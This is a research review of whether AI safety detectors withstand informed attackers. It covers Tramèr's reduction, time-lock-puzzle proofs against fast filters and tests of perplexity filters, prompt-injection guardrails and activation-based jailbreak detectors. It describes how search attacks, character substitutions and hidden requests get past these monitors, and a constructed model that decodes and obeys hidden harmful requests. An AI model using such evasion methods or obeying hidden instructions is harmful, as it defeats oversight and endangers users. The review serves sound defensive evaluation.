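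Florian Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time doesn't matter, letting a system refuse suspicious inputs at most doubles the size of the change to an input that it can withstand.

Tramèr illustrates this with two imaginary defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier claimed to get 90% of pictures right even when an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.016. Defence B can also reject pictures, and its designers claim 90% for changes of up to 0.031. Researchers would have doubted the first claim because the best classifier of the time achieved about 79%, but they had no comparable result for judging the second. Yet each claim implies the other if computing time is ignored.

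### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as a single system that either labels or rejects each picture. This guarded classifier is robust on a clean picture x, up to a distance ε, if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other picture within ε of x. Because it must label x, a system that rejects everything is not robust. An ordinary classifier cannot reject pictures, so to be robust up to a given distance it must correctly label every picture within that distance.

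Suppose the guarded classifier is robust on x up to ε. An attacker replaces x with an altered picture x̂, at most ε/2 away. Tramèr's new classifier receives only x̂ and does the following:

1. Run the guarded classifier on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that picture's label.
3. If there is no such picture, return a random label.

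The proof needs only the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Let x′ be the picture whose label the new classifier returns, which may be x̂ itself. Then

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is within ε of the original input x. The guarded classifier accepted x′, and it correctly labels everything it accepts within that distance, so its label for x′ is correct. The new classifier never has to guess, because the search area includes x, which the guarded classifier accepts.

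A number line can illustrate the same construction, with a clean cat at 0 and a clean dog at 10. The guarded classifier answers "cat" from −1 to 1 and "dog" from 9 to 11, and rejects everything else. It is robust up to a distance of 8, since no point within 8 of either animal gets the other's label. The new classifier should therefore be robust up to 4. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the guarded classifier rejects it. The new classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted points only between 0 and 1, and correctly answers "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 6, the guarded classifier still detects the attack by rejecting the input, but the new classifier searches from 2 to 10, finds accepted points only between 9 and 10, and wrongly answers "dog".

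Tramèr points out that this gap is familiar from error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in each group but correct only one.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that an ordinary classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a system with a detector that is robust up to ε. The system rejects a picture if the classifier gives a different label to any picture within ε/2 of it. If the system accepts an altered picture within ε of the original, the point halfway between the two is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels this halfway point correctly because it is close enough to the original, and gives the altered picture the same label because the system accepted it. The altered picture's label is therefore correct. However, the system also rejects clean pictures on which the classifier is not robust, so its accuracy on clean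 pictures drops to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

### What the search would cost

The search in step 2 makes the new classifier impractical. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture usually has 256 possible levels. With 256 levels, the 0.016 limit lets each number move up to four levels either way, so there are about 9^3,072 pictures to search, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Gradient descent would be faster, but it might miss the accepted pictures.

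A fast detector could therefore exist for a task that has no fast robust classifier. Other researchers have constructed artificial tasks for which learning a robust classifier takes an infeasible amount of computing, and Tramèr acknowledges that the reduction does not show that detection is also infeasible for those tasks. No one knows whether a fast reduction exists, and Tramèr thinks one is implausible, at least by this method.

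Even so, Tramèr argues that a slow classifier with record robustness would be astonishing. Nobody knew how to make image classifiers more robust by spending more computing time on them, and the main obstacle seemed to be a lack of data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training could already produce classifiers that labelled every training picture correctly under attack, but they made errors on new pictures. The reduction uses the detector unchanged and needs no further training data, so a robust detector would overcome a limit that had persisted through years of work on classifiers.

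### Checking published claims

Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors. For most of them, he had to calculate the claimed robust accuracy by subtracting from 100% the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. One CIFAR-10 detector, from Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues, had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves 56%. The subtraction may count some pictures twice, so the real claim could be stronger.

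The table compares some of these claims with the accuracy under attack of a leading robust classifier at half the distance.

| Detector | Pictures | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Robust classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 10% |
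| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet (photographs) | 76% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier well beyond the best then known, yet none of the papers announced such a breakthrough. It is much more likely that the designers overestimated their detectors than that they made a breakthrough without noticing. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed methods from three of the teams in the table (Grosse's, Feinman's, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's). Raghuram and colleagues' claim for MNIST was impossible, because it allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom can turn one digit into a genuine example of another, which no detector could distinguish from an unaltered image.

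Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treated their results as estimates of performance against the worst possible attack, which is a stronger claim than some of them had tested. The reduction constrains K, the success rate of informed attackers, but not U, the rate for unaware ones. So a detector can catch 99% of the attacks that ignore it without implying anything remarkable about classifiers.

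Some more recent figures are also lower under Tramèr's definition. A detector that flags 25% of clean pictures cannot be robust on more than 75% of pictures, however many altered ones it stops. The 93% that Yun and colleagues reported for BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier therefore falls to at most 75%.

The factor of two fits the best evidence available, which comes from *certified* defences. These come with a mathematical proof, for each picture, that no change within a given distance can succeed. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered was provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 pictures for changes of up to 0.016, and a certified detector by Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37% for changes up to twice as large. When both limits were doubled, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%.

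The comparison depends on the classifiers used as a benchmark, and Tramèr's date from 2021 or earlier. A claim that was implausible then needs checking against newer ones. The reduction can show that a detector probably has a vulnerability, but somebody still has to find an attack that exploits it, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long that will take.

*Two Heads are Actually Better than One (2023)* later used the reduction constructively. It derives a lower training-data requirement for defenders who can reject inputs and can also see the unlabelled test inputs before finalising their answers.

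### Attacks that are not small changes

The proof requires a true distance, one that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not qualify. The proof fits jailbreaks even less well, because an attacker can write a prompt from scratch, so there may be no clean original nearby for a search to find, and because a request to a chatbot has many acceptable answers instead of one correct label.

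Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, dropped the distance limit and let the attacker submit any input. They compared detection with *mitigation*, in which the defender must either compute a new, correct answer or refuse. For classification the two are equivalent, and each can be converted quickly into the other. A defender who can mitigate detects errors by also running the original classifier and flagging the input if the two labels differ, since only one label can be right. This does not solve Tramèr's open problem, because the robust classifier in that problem is never allowed to refuse.

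Comparing two answers does not reveal an attack when a task has many good answers. Two competent poets given the same subject will write different poems. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task of this kind where an attack can be mitigated but not detected, assuming that certain cryptographic tools exist. Its questions come in levels of difficulty, and every valid answer is itself a harder question. The attacker feeds the model its own answers until it reaches a question the model cannot handle, and encryption hides the question's level from a detector. A defender who trained on K examples can still answer correctly by drawing roughly √K new ones after the question arrives, which is on the order of a thousand if K is a million.

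On this artificial task, withstanding an attack is easier than detecting it. Extra computing after the input arrives also helps, though Tramèr doubted that it would for image classifiers. Evidence from real systems is mixed. According to Gluch and Goldwasser, Croce and colleagues found in 2022 that image defences that do extra computing on each input did not improve on ordinary defences under adaptive attack. Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models withstand many kinds of attack better when they reason for longer, though attackers can sometimes cut the reasoning short or divert it.

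### Detectors that are weaker than the main model

A chatbot's detector is usually much smaller than the chatbot, because every request has to wait for it and the developer has to pay to run it. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-5 or Gemini. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that the speed that makes such filters attractive also limits their security, because the main model may be able to work out something that its detector cannot.

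Ball and colleagues turned this into a theorem using *time-lock puzzles*, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of time to open, even with many computers working in parallel. To open the original version, a solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4. The answer is then 2^4, or 16. With large primes and a large t, this shortcut saves the maker an enormous amount of work. The theorem assumes that solvers have no shortcut of their own, which nobody has proved.

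Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a main model and a way of generating adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful answers. No input detector that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones. In the proof, each adversarial prompt contains a locked request, hidden in the kind of arbitrary wording choices that any innocent prompt contains. Only the main model runs long enough to unlock the request, so a detector that accepts the innocent prompts must also accept nearly all the adversarial ones.

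This is a different problem from obscurity. The attacker only needs to know that the detector is fast, not how it works, so the detector provides no protection against such prompts even if its design is secret.

However, Ball and colleagues built their main model to fail. It looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds. They call this behaviour "stylized", and say that the odd behaviour other researchers observed in real models does "not instantiate our construction". They argue that one bad example is enough because an outside body, such as a regulator, may need a filter that works for every model. This is a good reason for a regulator not to rely on one universal filter, but a much weaker argument against a company's detector, which only has to work for that company's model. Quanta's headline, that protections "will always have holes", goes further than the theorem.

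The theorem also applies only if the detector is much faster than the main model. If the puzzle takes t steps to open, the theorem covers detectors that take fewer than about t^a steps, where a is an unspecified number below 1. If a were one half and t were a trillion, the detector would have to be about a million times faster. A detector a hundred times smaller than its chatbot might therefore fall outside the theorem. But comparing parameters alone can understate the gap in speed, because a chatbot that reasons for a long time before answering can take many more steps than a detector that reads the request once.

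The system also doesn't have to rely on a perfect input detector alone. Once the constructed model unlocks the request, it gives the same answer it would have given to the plain version. An output detector could block that answer if the harm were easy to recognise.

### Answers whose harm is hard to judge

Ball and colleagues proved a separate theorem about output detectors. For any main model and prompt, they can construct a second model of similar speed and a measure of harm by which the second model's answers are harmful. No efficient detector can distinguish these answers from the first model's harmless ones, even if the detector runs for longer than the main model. Computing the measure of harm can take much longer still, and in the proof it requires solving a puzzle hidden in the answer.

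The theorem therefore concerns harm that takes a lot of work to discover. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a complicated business plan that saves money by quietly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. Readable instructions for a chemical weapon are closer to the easy case, although a detector still needs knowledge of chemistry to recognise them. They would become hard to detect again if the main model disguised them and the user had time to unlock them. Glukhov and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024, but one of their attacks relied on a secret shared by the model and the user, which the time-lock version does not need.

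Some defences reword each prompt before passing it on. Ball and colleagues extend their result to these defences using ideas from *watermarking*, which hides a signal in text. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of rewording, so can a hidden request. They note that no known watermark survives every possible edit, so a more thorough rewording may still work if it keeps the meaning of honest requests.

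### Would an equally strong detector be enough?

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. Their theorems support this only loosely. They show that detectors much weaker than the main model fail for some models, but not that every weaker detector fails or that an equally powerful one succeeds. They also show that an attacker who shares a secret key with the main model can defeat any input detector that runs in a practical amount of time, even one more powerful than the model.

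*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment (2025)*, an earlier version of the work, concludes in philosophical terms that a system's intelligence and its judgment cannot be kept in separate parts. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had proposed guarding powerful AI agents with a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but pursue no goals, and they accepted that such a guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with so capable a guard would still use the untrusted system. One possible answer is that a guard that only estimates risks cannot carry out the agent's tasks.

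A developer could also use a detector that reads the main model's internal activity. The theorems do not rule this out, because they concern filters that treat the main model as a black box. Such a detector could, in principle, look for the hidden request after the main model has unlocked it. It would not have to solve the puzzle itself, though it would still have to recognise what the model had found. Ball and colleagues recommend that government auditors have access to a model's parameters.

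## Do detectors for language models hold up against attackers who know them?

Most detectors that researchers have seriously tried to break have failed, often within a few dozen attempts. The main exceptions are some detectors from 2026 that withstood white-box attacks by their own designers. Outsiders have since tested one and found that it misses attacks that were already public.

### From pixels to words

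An attacker can change an image by making a pixel slightly brighter, but text doesn't allow such small changes. Language models read text as *tokens*, words or parts of words from a fixed list, so the attacker has to replace one token with another. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and is a poor guide to replacing a whole token, so the attacker's program must try many replacements to find one that helps. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that the leading automated attack takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier, which helps the defender.

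Attackers of language models have an advantage because there is no limit on how far they can change an input. An altered picture of a cat must still look like a cat, or the classifier isn't wrong to call it something else. Instructions for a weapon are equally dangerous however the user asked for them, so the attacker can write anything that fits into the model's input. Jain and colleagues suggest limiting the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change, which would give a defence credit for making attacks require more computation.

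Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that programs found the strongest attacks on image classifiers, whereas human experts often find the strongest attacks on language models. People can use persuasion, role play and long conversations, which are hard to express as a quantity for a program to minimise.

Harm is also harder to define than a wrong label. An attacker's program can't directly minimise a loss for "not harmful enough", so it may optimise for a stand-in, such as an answer that begins by agreeing to help. Defenders can't prove a system safe from an outcome that nobody has defined. Testers often use another language model to judge the answers, and its judgements can be wrong. When Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of harm that somebody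 could act on. Published attack success rates may therefore be too high. They can also be too low when a defence's output filter resembles the judge, because the filter blocks answers the judge would have counted and lets through harmful ones the judge also misses.

### Filters for improbable text

Early automated attacks on chatbots tended to produce gibberish, which suggested a simple detector. A language model already estimates how likely each token is, given the tokens before it. *Perplexity* summarises these estimates for a text of n tokens:

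log(perplexity) = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, and 10,000 if it gives every token a probability of one in 10,000. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. A windowed filter checks short stretches of the prompt separately, so it can catch a burst of gibberish in a long and otherwise normal text.

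Jain and colleagues tested both filters on five small chatbots. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in a standard set of harmful requests, so the filters let all of those requests through when they were unmodified. A perplexity filter is meant to detect traces of an attack, and the main model still has to refuse harmful requests that are well written. Against automated attacks that had succeeded on up to 96% of requests, the windowed filter caught every attack and the plain filter missed at most 1%.

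Jain and colleagues then attacked the filters with full knowledge of them, by adding a weighted perplexity term to the attack's loss. Metzen and colleagues had beaten their own image detector with a similar weighted sum, but here the program couldn't both keep perplexity low and make the attack work. With a tenth of the weight on perplexity, its attacks nearly always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With more weight on perplexity, the attacks worked less well than the harmful request on its own. Even the best variant they tried passed the windowed filter only 32% of the time.

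Jain and colleagues called this a stark departure from the experience with images. They attributed the difference to the attacker's limited options, since the program could only swap about 20 tokens for others, whereas a small colour image has 3,072 numbers that can all be adjusted slightly. They left open whether better search programs would change the result. They also thought the filter too imprecise to use alone, because the windowed version flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions.

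*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes an attack with a better search, which took the filter into account throughout and beat it on a model with strong safety training, apparently for the first time. The filter's threshold was loose, chosen to let 99.9% of ordinary text through, so this doesn't show that a stricter filter would have failed as badly. But it suggests that the filter held up in 2023 partly because the attack was weak, as with the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

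Attackers can also avoid gibberish. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. The filter can also wrongly flag code, web addresses and mathematics. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), one automated attack raised the highest perplexity in only 2 of 21 examples.

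In the most recent tests, Tehabsim and colleagues ran a windowed perplexity filter against twelve families of published jailbreaks on four models, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts. On three of the models, it caught every attack from one family that relies on odd-looking text, but averaged over all twelve families, it caught only 12 to 25%. A perplexity filter can therefore stop one kind of attack with little computation, but most other kinds get past it even when the attacker doesn't know how it works.

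### Twelve defences and stronger attackers

The largest test of informed attacks on language-model defences is *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Milad Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. It appeared in October 2025 and later at USENIX Security 2026. The researchers tested twelve recent defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

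The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, which they found unreliable for text. The second was a language model they trained by rewarding successful attacks. The third was a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for prizes. The researchers picked the method they thought most likely to beat each defence and checked the successes by hand.

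Three of the defences add instructions to the main model's prompt. Two of these are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. Attack success rates against them were as low as 1% for a fixed set of attacks but over 95% for the search. Against the third, 98% of attacks succeeded. Three other defences train the main model to resist attacks. The attack success rate against one of them, MetaSecAlign, rose from a reported 2% to 96%, and the other two failed in every case or nearly every case.

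Two more defences rely on a secret check, and one of them, MELON, allows a rough measurement of obscurity. MELON protects AI *agents*, models that can take actions such as sending email. It runs the agent once with the user's request and once with a neutral request instead. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material it was reading, so MELON flags an attack. With one main model, the search succeeded 100% of the time without a defence (A), 76% against MELON when the attacker had no explicit knowledge of it (U), and 95% when the attacker knew its paper and code (K). Of the 24 percentage points of protection, 5 were robust and 19 came from obscurity. Even the "unaware" attacker could watch how the guarded system responded, so an attacker with less feedback might have done worse.

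The remaining four defences detect prompt injection. PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and Meta's PromptGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is proprietary. The researchers tested all four on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails or calendar entries. The search could make up to 800 attempts at each task.

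The table's results use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, except in the last column, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The second column shows how many of its ordinary tasks the agent still completed.

| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median attempts before success | Success of the search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
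| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

In these tests, the attacker's search received each detector's verdict and confidence score, but not its parameters. An attacker with the parameters could do at least as well. An outsider attacking a commercial product may learn only that an attempt was blocked, without a confidence score to show whether it came close. The results therefore don't establish how quickly such an outsider would succeed.

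Most of the jump in success from the fixed attack to the search occurred because the search was a much better attack, so the jump doesn't measure how much the detectors relied on obscurity. Even with no detector, success rose from 30% to 100% on Gemini and from 0% to 75% on GPT-5 Mini. A fairer comparison is within the search column, between results with and without a detector. On Gemini, the detectors lowered the search's success by 10, 6, 10 and 29 points, which is the protection that held up against this attacker. The researchers didn't test how much more protection the detectors would have offered against an equally skilled attacker who was unaware of them.

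PIGuard achieved its 29 points while roughly halving the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The researchers doubt that it would remain as robust if tuned to an acceptable false positive rate. Detectors also made the attacker work only somewhat harder, raising the median number of attempts per successful attack from 13 to between 21 and 46. These medians exclude tasks where the search never succeeded. The figures for Protect AI also exclude some tasks that its detector made impossible by deleting information the attacker wanted.

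Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes. A detector that sees only the note can't easily distinguish a request the user would welcome from one an attacker planted, and a stricter threshold would also block genuine notes. An altered image at least differs from a natural one, but an injection may be entirely ordinary text that is an attack only because of its origin and the attacker's purpose.

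*The Attacker Moves Second* also says that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the problem, but its evidence for this is thin. The researchers mostly tested each defence in isolation, though they also paired the detectors with MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist injection. The search succeeded 96% of the time against that model alone, 82% with Model Armor added and 64% with PIGuard added. The twelve defences didn't include large detectors such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which may behave differently from small ones. FAR.AI's STACK study tested layered defences more directly.

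### People who didn't know about the detectors

In the human competition, participants attacked agents in 40 challenges for a share of $20,000. They could watch an agent reason and act, and could retry as often as they liked. The organisers hid the models' names and did not say that some agents had defences, but participants still beat all 40 challenges.

This result counts against the detectors. It also counts against the claim that they offer security by obscurity, because these attackers succeeded through persistence and feedback without being told that there was a detector.

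The success rates per submission are harder to interpret. With one version of Gemini, 9% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 24% with it. Success rates were also higher with Protect AI's detector in some comparisons. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who tried each challenge and how much practice they had. The competition is good evidence that people could beat the detectors, but it doesn't reliably show how much the detectors slowed them down.

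Of the 29 tasks that both people and the search attempted, the participants together succeeded on all 29 and the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each task while the search ran once. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded on 75%, and two others did worse than the search. An automated test's failure to beat a detector is therefore weak evidence that the detector can't be beaten.

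### Commercial and open detectors

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested six detectors: two versions of Protect AI's and one each from Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Vijil. They describe their access to five of these as white-box, but they mean that they could see confidence scores. The sixth, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, returned only a verdict.

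Researchers took prompts from public collections of attacks and altered either their characters, to exploit how detectors read text, or their words, to exploit how detectors weigh them. The character changes require no knowledge of the detector. Averaged over twelve such changes, 88% of altered prompt injections got past Vijil's detector, 72% got past Azure Prompt Shield and 20% got past the newer Protect AI model. For word changes, the averages ranged from 3% for Meta's detector to 95% for the older Protect AI model.

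Some of these detectors were weak even before anyone tried to evade them. Azure Prompt Shield recognised only 59% of the injections in their original form, and the older Protect AI model recognised 38%. Vijil's detector had recognised 99%, so its failure shows more clearly that a detector can work until somebody tries to evade it. Resistance to one method of evasion is also weak evidence of resistance to another. Meta's detector did very well against changed words, but the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* got past a later version in 94% of tasks with Gemini.

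Hackett and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could use one detector to learn about another. They used Protect AI's confidence scores to decide which words to change, then sent the altered prompts to Azure Prompt Shield. For prompt injections, this raised the success rate of seven of the eight attack methods, and the highest rate rose from 70% to 73%. The gain is small, but it supports the critics' premise that attackers can make progress against a detector without obtaining it.

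Hackett and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector classifies it as harmless, whether or not the main model would then have followed it. They checked that altered prompts still worked, but say this needs more rigorous measurement. They told the companies about their findings before publishing, so current versions of the products may do better.

### Detectors that withstood their designers' attacks

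Some detectors monitor the main model's internal activity instead of its text, and attackers who can see that activity have defeated many of them. Some designers now report such failures themselves. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes an adaptive test in which the detector flagged none of the attacks, although they hadn't been designed to evade it. The attacks succeeded on 98% of requests to one model and 94% to another. The paper claims only that the detector recognises new kinds of unsafe input from people who aren't trying to evade it.

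*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim in the other direction. At each layer of the main model, its detector, MTK, ranks 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts by how closely the model's internal activity on them resembles its activity on the new prompt. MTK then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless references. If the 14 closest references are all harmful and the next is harmless, that harmless reference has a rank of 15.

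A harmless prompt usually stays near other harmless prompts in every layer of the model. A jailbreak tends to resemble harmful requests in some layers and harmless ones in others, because it has to both carry a harmful request and get the model to answer it. MTK learns what harmless sequences of ranks look like and flags unusual ones, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

Zhang and colleagues attacked MTK and four older detectors, using full access to the detectors and the main models. They set the detectors to flag about 5% of harmless prompts. The attacks fooled both the main model and the older detectors 60% of the time on average with Llama 2 as the main model, and 88% with Vicuna. Against MTK, the rates were 17% with Llama 2 and 13% with Vicuna. In 27 variations of the attack on Llama 2, the rate against MTK never exceeded 19%.

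These figures are uncertain because of how Zhang and colleagues calculated them. They multiplied the attack's success rate against the main model by the share of attacks that the detector missed, which is valid only if the two outcomes are independent. For Llama 2, this gave 0.72 × 0.24 = 0.17, or 17%. If the attacks that MTK missed were also the ones most likely to work, the true rate could be as high as 24%.

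A larger doubt is whether the search for attacks was strong enough. Ranks change in jumps, so the attacker has to optimise a smooth substitute, as with some of the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. Zhang and colleagues tried three substitutes, and a better one might succeed. The attacks on MTK also used a weighted sum of two losses, an approach that Bryniarski and colleagues found wasteful. Still, the results show that evading the detector conflicts with attacking the main model. MTK caught only 29% of attacks in the variation that evaded it most often, but that variation worked on the main model only 21% of the time.

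Outsiders have tested MTK, but only with ready-made attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the released code on the four main models it supports. They first set the threshold so that MTK flagged 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection of instructions. At that threshold, it flagged 12 to 27% of real users' harmless prompts. Resetting the threshold on real prompts reduced false positives to between 3 and 5%, but average detection across twelve families of attack was then only 55 to 74%. For one family, detection rates on three of the four models were only 11%, 3% and 0.2%. With a target of 1% false positives, which is closer to what a busy chatbot would need, average detection was 12 to 37%.

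These misses limit what the white-box test can show, because an attacker who knows that MTK overlooks a family of attacks can use that family and skip the difficult search. Tehabsim and colleagues measured whether MTK noticed the prompts, not whether the main models then gave harmful answers, so attacks could succeed less often than MTK misses them. But the low figures from Zhang and colleagues cover one kind of attack, and may also depend on a stricter threshold than a chatbot's users would tolerate.

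Tehabsim and colleagues then tried to catch the missed family by replacing some of MTK's harmful references with examples resembling it. Detection of that family rose to 100% on two models, but detection of the other families fell. On a third model, detection of both the missed family and the others fell, with the average for the others dropping from 47% to between 10 and 14%.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) first broke JBShield, a detector built by other researchers. Some attacks designed to evade JBShield had a reported success rate of 0%, but Derya and Sunar's improved attack reached 53%. They then built a replacement called RTV, which measures how strongly the main model's internal activity points towards refusing. RTV takes this measurement at three layers and five positions in the prompt, and flags the prompt if the 15 numbers look typical of neither harmless requests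 nor plainly harmful ones.

RTV caught every prompt from the attack that had beaten JBShield. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV knowing fully how it worked. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many search steps. They attribute this to the same sort of conflict that hampered the attacks on MTK, since the attacker has to suppress the signs of refusal while keeping the overall pattern normal.

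RTV has the same weakness as MTK, however. It caught only 58% of prompts from a well-known attack in which one language model rewrites requests to another, and 72% from a second published method. JBShield, the detector RTV was meant to replace, caught 77% and 97%. Some missed prompts would have failed against the main model, but an attacker who knew RTV's record would start with these two methods instead of the one that succeeded 7% of the time. Derya and Sunar tested RTV on a single model with 8 billion parameters, and planned to release their code only after peer review.

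## When do several layers multiply an attacker's work, and when do they only add to it?

Layers multiply an attacker's work if the attacker has to beat them all in one attempt and learns nothing from failed attempts. If the attacker can beat them one at a time and combine the results, each new layer adds only the work of beating it. In most of the layered defences that researchers have attacked so far, the layers came closer to adding work than to multiplying it.

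### Misses that overlap

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, 0.1% of attacks get past all three when the misses are independent, but 10% do when every layer misses the same attacks.

Real layers usually fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for two layers that see the same inputs. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

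p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the formula implies that both miss 1% when ρ is 0, 1.9% when it is 0.1, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of attacks that get through, compared with no correlation. But at a correlation of 0.5, the second layer still stops almost half of the attacks that the first one misses.

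Layers can fail together even if they have nothing in common, because some attacks are hard for any detector to recognise. Suppose one attack in five is hard, and each layer misses half of the hard attacks and none of the easy ones. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks. Even if the layers miss hard attacks independently of each other, three layers together miss 0.2 × 0.5³, or 2.5%, of all attacks, which is 25 times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

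All these figures describe a fixed mix of attacks, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of passing all three layers, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. An attacker who learns from failed attempts can do better.

### Three thousand tries or a billion

Suppose each layer takes 1,000 tries to beat. If the attacker can beat each one separately, three layers take 3,000 tries. If the attacker can see only whether an attempt beat all three, the total can approach 1,000³, or a billion. Similarly, a bicycle lock with three wheels of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel each wheel click into place needs at most 30 tries.

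The attacker needs 3,000 tries if they can tell when a layer has failed and can beat the next layer without undoing their progress against the last one. They need a billion if each try has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance against each layer and they learn nothing from failures. If the layers all have the same weakness, 1,000 tries are enough to beat all three. The attack can't succeed if no input gets past every layer.

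A simple model connects the two totals. Suppose the attacker can see which layer blocked an attempt, and that a change aimed at a new layer has a chance q of still getting past each layer already beaten. The second layer then takes 1,000/q tries and the third takes 1,000/q², so the total is

1,000 × (1 + 1/q + 1/q²)

The total is 3,000 if q is 1, 7,000 if q is one half, 111,000 if q is one tenth, and about a billion if q is one thousandth. The defender therefore wants layers that have conflicting requirements, so that a change that gets past one is likely to trigger another. Such conflicts hampered the attacks on the image detector from Yun and colleagues and on the jailbreak detector MTK.

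Counting tries is a sensible way to measure the work of an attacker who has to guess. A white-box attacker can instead calculate which changes would help against all the layers at once.

### Combining weak image defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several weak image defences could be combined into a strong one. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and every defence. Two of the three combinations tested had parts that their designers had chosen to work well together.

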